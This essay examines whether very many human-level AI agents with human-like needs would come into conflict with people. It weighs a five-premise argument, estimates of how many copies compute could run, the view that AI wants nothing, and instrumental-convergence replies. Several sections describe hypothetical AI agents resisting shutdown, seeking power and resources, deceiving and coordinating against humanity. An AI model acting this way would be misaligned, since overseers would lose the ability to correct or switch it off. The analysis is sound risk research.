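# Conflict between people and large numbers of human-level AI agents with human-like motivations

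## The question and the terms it depends on

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are trying to build systems that can do most of the work people do at a computer. Software is easy to copy, so if they succeed, millions or even billions of these systems could run at the same time. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have begun to ask whether people could live peacefully alongside so many artificial agents. The answer depends largely on what the agents would want, and researchers and others tend to start from one of two very different assumptions about their motivations.

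The agents can be pictured as a second population. They want to survive and be secure, and perhaps also to have standing among their peers and make more of their kind, and they plan for these things as people do. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, comes close to this picture. It compares a large number of hostile AI systems to a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the Internet.

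In the other picture, the agents are a workforce with no wants of their own. They write software, design bridges and run simulations. They stop when the work is done and have no stake in what happens next. The charter of OpenAI, a leading AI company, describes its goal purely in terms of work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The philosopher Simon Goldstein, who quotes the charter in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects many people to assume that AI agents will always be docile. If they are right, there is almost no chance of a war with AI agents.

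### Terms

A *human-level agent* is an AI system that can plan and carry out most work a person could do from a computer, but is not far more capable than people. It could, for example, do the job of an accountant who works from home, which includes reading email, asking clients for missing receipts, deciding which tasks to do first and filing tax returns before the deadline. Karnofsky uses nearly the same definition. Goldstein's is narrower and covers only systems that have human-level power, reason strategically (they anticipate what others will decide and plan around it) and have goals that conflict with humanity's. That suits a paper about how conflicts turn into wars, but the definition has to leave goals open when the question is whether a conflict would arise at all.

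A *need* is something that an agent wants for its own sake, or must have to keep going, and whose satisfaction uses resources. Here, an agent "wants" something if it reliably plans and acts to get it, whether or not it also feels anything. Food is a need for people, who want it without any further reason and die without it, and growing it takes land and water. A refrigerator must have electricity to keep going but does nothing to get it, whereas an agent that would act to keep its power on could come into conflict with anyone who wanted to cut it.

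*Human-like motivations* are the kinds of needs people have, such as survival, security, status, companionship, fairness and offspring (or, for software, copies). For example, an employee who resigns because a colleague with the same duties earns more is acting on a need for fairness, and may well lose money by doing so.

An *instrumental goal* is something an agent seeks only because it helps with another goal. A driver who stops for petrol wants it for the journey, and would no longer want it if the journey were cancelled. Goldstein restates an argument, called *instrumental convergence*, that goes back to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. It holds that more power, autonomy and resources would help an AI system achieve whatever it is trying to do, so systems with different aims would tend to seek them. Instrumental goals can look a lot like needs from outside, but unlike needs, they lapse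 once the goal they serve is achieved. A system whose only aim was to prove a theorem would have a reason to avoid shutdown only until it finished the proof.

*Resource competition* occurs when what one party uses is no longer available to another, whether or not anyone is hostile. Two farms that pump from the same aquifer compete for water even if the farmers are friends or have never met.

*Violent conflict* is large-scale, sustained use of force by one party against another to get its way. A civil war over who governs a province qualifies, but a bar brawl is too small and brief. Goldstein defines war in similar terms and deliberately leaves open who would fight on the AI side, which could be a single very powerful system, a swarm of identical weaker ones, or a union, corporation or government of differing agents.

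### Competing, having opposed interests, and fighting

Even if AI agents would use the same electricity as people, we would need a separate argument to show that this would make them people's enemies, and another to show that this would lead to war.

People can compete for a resource without having opposed interests. Two drivers who fill up at the same petrol station are, strictly speaking, competing, since a litre that goes into one tank cannot go into the other. But neither has any reason to mind while the station has thousands of litres. Their interests become opposed when an outcome that is better for one is worse for the other, as would happen if the station had only ten litres left.

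People and AI agents can also have conflicting interests when neither is using up a resource. Goldstein discusses two such disputes that could arise: whether people keep the means to switch an agent off, and whether an agent may improve its own abilities. Generating more electricity would not resolve either dispute, because both affect how much power each side will later have over the other.

Fighting is only one way to settle a clash of interests. The buyer and seller of a house have directly opposed interests over the price, but they usually reach a deal. Goldstein observes that most conflicts between states or armed groups also end without war, because war kills people and destroys some of the wealth at stake. The *bargaining model of war*, the theory on which Goldstein's paper rests, starts from this fact and tries to explain why some parties fight anyway. So even if we had conclusive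 evidence that AI agents and people would want the same power stations, we would still need most of the argument that they would fight over them.

### The argument for conflict

Spelled out in full, the argument that people and human-level agents are likely to end up in violent conflict has five premises:

1. There will be very many human-level agents.
2. They will have needs of their own.
3. Those needs will draw on resources that people also need.
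4. The competition will turn violent, rather than end in trade, legal rulings or bargains.
5. The agents will act together against people.

Writers on the subject tend to defend some of these and assume the others. Karnofsky's essay is largely about numbers. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million *copies* of it (running instances of the trained model), and then considers how a war with such a population would go. He supposes that the agents would "for some weird reason" want to overthrow humanity and would coordinate to do it, and leaves their motives to later essays. Goldstein argues briefly that AI goals will conflict with human ones, then spends most of the paper on the step from conflict to violence, with some pages on how agents might organise. He argues that goals will conflict because companies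 want goal-directed systems for their usefulness, training gives developers only indirect control over which goals a system learns, and instrumental convergence leads systems with many different goals to seek the same resources. This gives reasons to expect goals that clash with ours, but not a wish for status, company or fair treatment, so a reader who accepted everything in both works would still have little evidence about human-like needs.

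On the labour-and-engineering view, premise 2 is false. Someone who holds this view can accept that there will be billions of agents using enormous amounts of electricity, but denies that an agent would push for that electricity on its own account or object to losing it. The electricity is then a cost to the agents' owners, like diesel for a haulage firm, and any dispute over it is between people. This objection is effective because premise 3 depends on the agents having needs, and without needs they have no reason of their own to fight.

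Even if agents had no wants of their own, an instrumental goal could have the same effect as a need for as long as a task lasted, and some tasks do not end. An agent told to keep a company profitable might seek money and computing power indefinitely without caring about its own survival. Defenders of the workforce picture therefore have to show that agents would have no wants of their own, and that either their tasks or their pursuit of them would be limited.

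If only some of the premises hold, the outcome depends on which ones fail. A few agents, even with strong needs, would be a problem for police or engineers rather than armies, although software that can copy itself may not stay rare. If the agents' needs hardly overlapped with ours, the two populations could mostly leave each other alone. Goldstein mentions that AI systems may not care much about territory or physical resources. That would reduce the overlap, but agents cannot run without chips and electricity, which are physical resources too.

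If agents and people do compete but stay peaceful, they would outbid each other at auctions and sue each other in court, as companies do now. People might not like the result, because a party with little to offer and little to threaten with gets little out of a bargain, and the price of electricity or land could rise beyond what many households can pay. If the competition turned violent but the agents did not unite, the likely outcome would be a war with people and agents on both sides. That could be terrible, but it would resemble past human wars more than a war between humanity and AI.

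The argument depends on all five premises, so doubts about them compound. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be about 3 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how someone can find every premise plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely. The risk of war could be higher than the product, though, because violence could start even if a premise were false. For instance, people might attack a population of agents out of fear, even if the agents had no needs.

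### How the question differs from the one about superintelligence

Much of the best-known writing on AI risk concerns a single system far more intelligent than any person. Karnofsky summarises Bostrom's version, in which the system could do its own research into better AI, break into software across the world, manipulate people, develop new weapons, and hold off on any takeover attempt that humans might detect in time to stop. There is little point in asking what deal such a system would accept. Goldstein compares the case to people stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less in a conflict as the imbalance of power grows, until models of strategy no longer apply.

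Human-level agents and people could do each other serious harm. Goldstein thinks systems at this level could probably carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks and chemical or biological terrorism. People can cut the power to servers. Karnofsky expects this would make things harder for hostile agents but probably would not stop a large population of them. When each side can hurt the other, both have a reason to hold back and something to trade. Agents whose labour is valuable could go on strike, which Goldstein imagines as an early form of collective action among them, and their employers could offer terms to end the strike.

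All this assumes that the two sides are roughly matched as groups, which does not follow from each agent being roughly a match for one person. A thousand human-level agents can do the work of a mid-sized company. Ten billion would outnumber humanity, and Karnofsky imagines a population of about that size with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. A population that large might have as little reason to bargain with people as a superintelligence would, even if no single agent were cleverer than a person.

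### AI capability in December 2026

The public AI models of December 2026 are not yet human-level agents, but they are improving quickly. METR, which tests what AI models can do, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that public models are rapidly improving at the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data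 in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, though errors in the human completion times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low.

Models do worse where success is harder to check. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year earlier. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety reports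 that Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, completed 15.8 per cent of a set of real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional had. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent when the test first came out. A system that could do most remote work would need to complete well over half of such projects.

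## How many human-level agents there could be

One reason to expect a very large number of agents is that training an AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A company only has to train the model once, and can then use the same computers to run a great many copies.

### Why training costs so much more than running

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter the model uses (parameters are the numbers adjusted during training). Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because the computer also has to work out how to change each parameter. But most of the difference in computation between training a model and running one copy comes from the number of tokens. Developers train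 leading models on tens of trillions of tokens, and one copy writing at the speed of human thought would need about a hundred thousand years to write that many.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. An AI copy working at this rate around the clock would produce about 263 million tokens a year. Suppose the model was trained on 30 trillion tokens. If it has N parameters, training took 6N operations per token, and running a copy takes 2N per token. The computing used for training could therefore run about 340,000 copies for a year, whatever the model's size. If training took only three months, the same machines could run four times as many copies at once. Real ratios vary because developers also train models by having them practise tasks, and working copies use computing to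 read as well as write.

### Karnofsky's estimate from 2022

Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay makes the same kind of calculation with much bigger numbers. He took them from a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, which uses the human brain and other biological yardsticks to estimate how much computing human-level AI would need. He assumes that the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the number of copies that could run for a year is:

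10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3 × 10⁸

That is about 300 million agents. Karnofsky points out that this is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and more than a hundred times the US armed forces, including reserves. It is also 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion.

Karnofsky's two inputs differ from Cotra's central estimates. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing in her estimate. For training, he assumes ten times the computing that her report expected to be available in 2036, the arrival date he uses, which is still only around the 30th percentile of what one of her methods suggests training would need. He chose both figures to fit that early date, and he thinks her central assumptions would give more copies. He also treats 300 million as a starting point. The population could grow into the billions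 if the copies earned money to rent more hardware or found ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

Our World in Data, which draws on Epoch AI's records, gives the highest estimate of training computation so far as about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is roughly a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure of 10³⁰, although about half of the notable models in the records have no estimate, including many of the newest. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If the largest training runs kept growing at that rate, they would pass 10³⁰ operations in 2031, five years before Karnofsky's date.

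The table shows how many copies could run for a year on each amount of training computing. The lower rows show the number if each copy needs ten or a hundred times as much computing as Karnofsky assumed.

| Operations per second for one copy | Karnofsky's training run (10³⁰) | GPT-6 Astra's training run (9.4 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky's figure) | 300 million | 300,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (ten times more) | 30 million | 30,000 |
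| 10¹⁶ (a hundred times more) | 3 million | 3,000 |

Thirty million is about the number of software engineers in the world. Three million is more than the workforce of the world's largest employer, but less than a thousandth of the working-age population. A hundredfold error in one input is therefore enough to change the estimate from a population that could rival humanity to one the size of a very large company.

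Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ operations per second was a reasonable guess, judging by GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 100 to 600 billion operations per token and needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour. To work as fast as the person, it would have needed between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and Karnofsky's figure is towards the top of that range. But GPT-5 could not do most remote work, and a model capable of it might be larger or have to reason for longer.

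High running costs may not last either. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the price of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a copy that started out a hundred times too expensive would reach the intended price in less than two years. But the benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, and long office jobs may not get cheaper as quickly.

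### Counting from the world's chips

Karnofsky's calculation starts from the computers that trained the model, but these are only a small part of the hardware that could run it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of global AI computing in 2025. More recent estimates therefore start from the world's AI chips, or from the tokens that companies produce with them.

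In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks its models could already do. It started from GPT-5's output of about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing this by the 240,000 tokens a person thinks in a working day gives 80 million workers. Dividing it by the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for a day's worth of software tasks gives between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods, and its 90 per cent range runs from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000.

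*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an estimate on a personal website, gives almost the same number, 6.8 million, but for the whole world in early 2026. It assumes that a full-time worker produces 57.6 million tokens a month, about twelve times as many as Epoch AI's figure for thinking speed would give. Much of the disagreement over the size of AI populations comes from different assumptions about how many tokens make up a day's work.

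The most thorough recent estimate is by Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They projected how much high-bandwidth memory, which every leading AI chip needs, manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027, then used this to estimate how many chips companies could build and how many agents each chip could run. They found that between 33 and 171 million of today's most capable agents could run at the same time. Because agents can work around the clock, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

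These totals assume that every chip runs agents all the time. In a separate calculation of revenue, Li and Bye suppose that only 20 per cent of the computing serves paying customers. If the same share ran agents, there would be between 7 and 34 million of the most capable ones, none of them yet human-level. Still, if human-level agents need about as much computing to run as the leading agents of 2026, the chips that manufacturers will have shipped by the end of 2027 could do the work of Karnofsky's several hundred million. That figure no longer depends on a training run a thousand times larger than today's.

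It is harder to find out how many agents are in use today than how many the chips could run. MIT Media Lab's *The Invisible Economy* says that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks human employment but has no framework for measuring AI agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe even documenting the technical and safety features of agent products as difficult, and their *2025 AI Agent Index* does not count the copies in use.

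Traffic is the best available substitute for a count of agents. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long, multi-step agent work now makes up most of the load on commercial AI systems. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, agents account for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion, according to *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026). But agents use most of those tokens to reread what they have already seen, so using five times as many tokens does not mean they do five times as much work.

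### What could hold the numbers down

All that rereading takes time, which estimates based on arithmetic alone leave out. A model stores intermediate results for everything it has read in a session, and the chip has to fetch them from memory each time the model writes another token. The longer the session, the more time the chip spends fetching. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens all of Nvidia's newest chips, about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, could produce if they ran a single large open model. They could produce 20 billion tokens a second with requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens, which are common in long programming sessions.

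At the speed of human thought, about 8 tokens a second, the first figure would be enough for 2.4 billion AIs thinking at once, and the second for only 60 million. A human-level agent would need to keep track of a job for days or weeks, which puts it nearer the second case unless engineers find cheaper forms of memory. They are making some progress. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index of chip performance that includes memory and the links between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with sales data and finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

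Chip supply is a slower-moving limit. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon consumed more than 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins it to processors. AI companies therefore cannot get much more of either by outbidding other industries, and have to wait for new factories. A new memory factory costs 15 to 20 billion dollars and usually takes several years to start production, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, which cites industry forecasts that shortages could last through at least 2027.

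Money and electricity also limit how many agents could run. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching a trillion dollars a year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that speeding up chip production further would require dramatic changes in the economy. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Sites that large need power stations and grid connections big enough to supply them.

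So far these limits have slowed growth without stopping it. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. Even at 2.5-fold a year, a population of 100 million agents could reach a billion in two and a half years with no gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* judges that current trends can feasibly continue until 2030, and lists shortages of chips or energy, nervous investors and tight regulation among the most credible reasons they might not. The limits on chips and power are good evidence against a jump to many billions of agents within a year or two. They are much weaker evidence against tens of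 millions, because Li and Bye's estimate is already based on how much memory factories can make.

The remaining objection is that companies will not pay to run agents for which they have no work, and it would be hard to find work for hundreds of millions of new workers in a year. A firm that hired a million people overnight would have to decide what each of them should do, who should check the results and how to combine their work. Much of the work would also have to wait for things that software cannot speed up, such as clinical trials, building permits and customers' decisions. Li and Bye themselves warn that the supply of agents could exceed demand.

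Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, expects slower growth than the chip estimates would allow. Firstpost's *100 AI agents per worker* reports that he pictures the company's 75,000 employees working with 7.5 million agents in ten years. Even so, one in five of the 1,106 employed US adults in an Epoch AI and Ipsos survey said that AI already does work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. AI's lower price also encourages adoption. Epoch AI estimated that for $1 to $10, GPT-5 could do a debugging job that would take $50 to $100 of an engineer's time.

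AI companies could also use the agents for their own research into better AI, without waiting for customers. The leading developers have about 10,000 employees between them, so even a few million agents would greatly enlarge their workforce. But progress would not grow as much as the number of researchers. In work published by Epoch AI in July 2026, Phil Trammell argues that millions of virtual researchers may be limited by how well their work can be divided, coordinated and combined.

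### What counts as one agent

People are easy to count because each has one body and lives for decades, but software has no such unit. In the short-request case that Epoch AI modelled, a rack of 72 chips holds one set of *weights* (a model's parameters) and can serve about 870 users at once before adding more users stops increasing its total output. Counting sets of weights gives one agent in the rack, while counting sessions gives about 870, each with its own task and its own record of what has happened so far. Li and Bye count sessions, which is sensible for measuring how much the agents can do at once. It is less useful for working out how many separate parties there would be in a dispute, because all 870 start with the same dispositions, which may or may not make them allies.

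Copies can also be very short-lived. If 10 million sessions are running at any moment and each lasts an hour, about 88 billion agents will have existed over the course of a year. An agent that exists for an hour has little time to acquire property, a reputation or a grievance. But if each session leaves notes for the one that takes over its work, the whole chain might behave more like one employee who has been in the job for years.

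Agents that think faster than people complicate the count further. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Those copies would be superintelligent, but the same arithmetic would apply to human-level agents. A million copies at that speed would do as much thinking as 50 million at human speed, but there would still be only a million agents to attend meetings, watch buildings or vote.

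Agents can also split up and merge. An agent writing a large report might start a hundred helpers, give each a chapter to research, combine their findings and shut them down. While the helpers were running there would be 101 agents, but a person negotiating with them over pay might be dealing with just one, since the helpers would have no plans beyond their chapters. The number of agents with lasting memories and aims of their own matters most for a conflict, and it could be far smaller than the number of sessions. None of the estimates of computing capacity measures it.

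### From numbers to danger

Computers already do arithmetic that would once have taken billions of clerks, and this has not led to conflict between computers and people. Karnofsky calls a population of agents as large as humanity "a civilization-level problem" only because he supposes they are hostile. If they were not, the same number of agents would make the economy very productive.

Rare behaviour matters more in a large population. If one agent in a million turned against its owners, a company with a thousand agents would probably never see it happen, while a world with 100 million would have about a hundred such agents at any time. These cases might also have a common cause, because copies of one model share its flaws. Whatever led one copy to turn against its owners could lead many others to do so on the same day.

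People also have more control over this population than over any human one. A copy runs only while someone supplies chips and electricity, and today the supplier is nearly always a company that expects to profit from the copy's work. The number of agents will therefore depend on decisions by investors, regulators and customers as long as people own the hardware and can tell what is running on it.

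## The view that AI will do labour and engineering and want nothing for itself

Some well-informed people reject the second premise of the argument for conflict, that human-level agents will have needs of their own. They accept that AI can become as capable as people, or more so, but they think ordinary AI development gives a system abilities without giving it needs. In their view, we expect AI to have needs only because every intelligent creature we have met has had them. Their arguments come from evolutionary biology, the meaning of the word "goal" and engineering, and a reader can reject one and still accept the others.

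### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the evolutionary argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, so intelligence does not itself supply goals. Animals have survival instincts because those that did not try to stay alive left fewer descendants, however clever they were. AI systems have no such evolutionary history, they argue, so nothing required them to develop a survival instinct, and people can apply the systems' intelligence to whatever goals they choose.

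Zador and LeCun support this with comparisons between animals. Female Asian elephants, which are among the most intelligent animals, live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Male elephants often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either. The wish to dominate therefore seems to be linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. LeCun has since made the same point about companies in a social media post, described by The Decoder, where he observed that the smartest person does not automatically become the boss.

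These comparisons are good evidence that high intelligence can exist without a wish to dominate, but not that it can exist without a wish to survive. A female elephant that never fights for rank still looks for water and runs from fire. Zador and LeCun's only argument about survival is the one about origins, and it has a gap. Natural selection explains why animals have needs, but other processes may produce them too. Software might acquire needs by learning to imitate people, for instance, or through selection pressures of its own. Still, the argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects agents to have needs. They have to explain where the needs would come from, beyond pointing to the agents' high intelligence.

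### Two meanings of "goal"

We say that a salmon's goal is to reach the river where it hatched, and that a navigation app's goal is to find the fastest route. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this double use of the word causes much of the fear of AI. He describes an evolved creature's goals as drives that it cannot bargain away, that stay the same across situations, and that belong to a single self trying to preserve itself. In his account, the goals people give a machine are narrow targets that apply only in a particular context and don't belong to a self. Someone who is hungry at work is still hungry on the train home, but a language model that has been helping with a tax return does not go on thinking about tax when the conversation ends, and it does nothing if nobody types anything.

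Boudry applies the same reasoning to deception. Genes for misleading wing markings spread among moths because the markings fool predators, even though the moths know nothing about them. A deployed language model gets no comparable benefit from misleading a user, because its future does not depend on whether the lie works. Boudry concludes that the model only appears to deceive, much as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to be in love.

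His essay *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (2026), which the website Human Progress also published, gives the example of a chess program that chooses the moves most likely to win but will not resist if someone switches it off just before checkmate. This is weak evidence about how a human-level agent would behave, because a chess program chooses only among legal moves and has no way to resist. A human-level agent that reads a company's email could find out that someone was planning to switch it off, and could try to prevent it.

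Part of this dispute is about words. Boudry describes an exchange between Séb Krier of Google and the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI. Krier criticised the group for assuming that AI capabilities must come as a single entity with its own drives. The group replied that people who build AI systems talk about the systems' motivations because this helps to predict the systems' behaviour. For the question of conflict, only the predictions matter. An agent that reliably plans and acts to stay switched on is in conflict with people who want to switch it off, whether or not we call its goal a motivation.

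Experimenters can test Boudry's distinction. If he is right, an AI system's aims should lapse when the context changes, and the system should let people override them. He also accepts that imitation can itself be dangerous. Language models learn from accounts of people who lie and manipulate, and he thinks this is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

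### AI as a set of services

Companies may have no good reason to build agents with lasting needs, even if they can. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services. One service translates documents, another drives cars, another suggests designs to engineers, and some develop new services. Together they could do everything people might want from a general-purpose agent, without any service pursuing a goal for the whole collection.

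Eric Drexler's favourite example is translation. A translation system works better if it knows about chemistry, history and human motives, and there is no obvious limit to how much useful knowledge it could have. But its task is still only to turn text in one language into text in another, so even superhuman breadth of knowledge is compatible with a narrow task. Drexler finds support for this in Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Writers on AI risk often cite the thesis to warn that a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, but Drexler points out that its goal could equally well be to finish one task on time and within budget.

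An obvious difficulty is that many valuable projects are large. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, answers that organisations already know how to divide up large projects. Suppose a government wants a railway tunnel. Several AI systems could draw up competing plans while others looked for faults, and officials would choose between the plans. Specialised systems would then do separate parts of the work, each with its own budget and limited authority, and other systems would check the results so that officials could revise the plan. None of the systems would have the tunnel as its goal, so none would have a reason to defend it if the government changed its mind. Many of them would also exist only briefly. Drexler notes that one AI "system" may already consist of dozens of models that start up for a task and stop when it ends.

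LeCun and the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity also see AI as a tool. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, LeCun predicts that AI will work like "a staff of diligent research assistants". The assistants may be better than scientists at solving problems, but scientists will still decide what they work on. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he also compares AI safety to aeroplane safety and recommends giving systems objectives and built-in guardrails. Computational Complexity (2025) accepts that AI carries serious risks but rejects the prediction that it will kill everyone. It argues that this prediction depends on treating computer systems as agents, which "substitutes metaphor for mechanism".

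Companies could therefore build AI without lasting goals, but they may not. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, also wants AI that is not an agent. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world rather than act in it, and could monitor systems that do act. But Bengio says companies are investing in agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck" (Fortune, 2026).

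The spread of agents is consistent with Drexler's view, since a coding agent that fixes one bug and then stops fits his picture. He would be wrong if customers came to prefer agents with open-ended assignments. They might, because dividing a job into pieces, setting a budget for each and reviewing the results all take effort, and an owner who could just tell an agent to run the business would save most of it.

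### The reply from instrumental convergence

The main reply to this view is that even if AI has no survival instinct, it could still behave as if it had one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to get coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, develop the example in *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When their robot crosses a street, it will not roll in front of a truck, because it can work out that a smashed robot cannot deliver coffee. It does not need the fear that keeps a person out of traffic. They then extend the argument to resources. Matter and energy are useful for almost every goal, so an agent could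 pursue almost any goal better with more of them. It would not have to be greedy or hate anyone to seek more, just as a chess program can beat you without any desire to win.

In his version of instrumental convergence, Bostrom lists five things that would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals: continuing to exist, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, having better technology and having more resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help agents with many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power. The strongest is that they will pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded.

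Thorstad accepts the weakest claim and thinks that the usual arguments fail to establish the strongest. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. To see whether AI might have similar scruples, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, because the purpose of a cure was to save lives. This shows that the model understood what a reasonable person would mean by the instruction, but it is much weaker evidence of what an agent would do with a real laboratory and a deadline.

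Thorstad's answer also does not fit well with the view that AI workers will want nothing for themselves. He refrains from robbing the bank because he cares about things other than money. An agent that cared only about its task would not have that kind of reason to refrain.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works out mathematically how much the convergence argument can predict. He defines power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including gambles between results. He assumes that the agent always chooses what best serves its goals, and that we know so little about those goals that we might as well treat them as random. Without assuming a survival instinct, he proves that if one option would let the agent do everything another would, and more, the agent is more likely to choose the option that gives it more power.

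But often neither option gives more power in this sense. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent, with the other nine at about 8 per cent each. The table shows how likely two different agents would be to get what they want.

| Agent's goal | Option A | Option B |
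|---|---|---|
| Avoid one particular outcome | 100 per cent | 92 per cent |
| Achieve one particular outcome | 11 per cent | 25 per cent |

The cautious agent should choose A and the ambitious one B. We cannot say which an agent would pick without knowing something about its goals, and the idea that agents seek power does not help. The one important exception Tarsney finds is the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty, which would attract nearly every agent in his model, whatever its goals.

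### An hour's work, a company and a thousand rivals

Drexler does not dispute the logic of instrumental convergence. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay in his newsletter AI Prospects, he calls such analyses "often correct given their conditions". The condition he has in mind is that the system persistently pursues an unbounded goal. His 2019 report also limits the argument to goals of indefinite scope and duration. So the two sides agree about a good deal, but they disagree about which kinds of goals agents will have.

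An engineering agent might have one hour and $20 of computing to redesign a steel bracket so that it weighs a tenth less and carries the same load. The agent has little use for most of the things on Bostrom's list. An investment would not yield a return within the hour, and retraining itself would take longer than the task. Once it has handed in the design, it has no reason to keep running. Any effort to gain power would use time and money that it needed for the bracket.

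Guarding against shutdown also becomes more useful as assignments get longer. Suppose that owners switch off 1 per cent of their agents each year for reasons unrelated to the agents' work. An agent with a one-hour task has about a one in 900,000 chance of being switched off before it finishes, so precautions would be almost useless. For an agent with a thirty-year assignment, the chance is 26 per cent, and precautions could greatly improve its chance of success.

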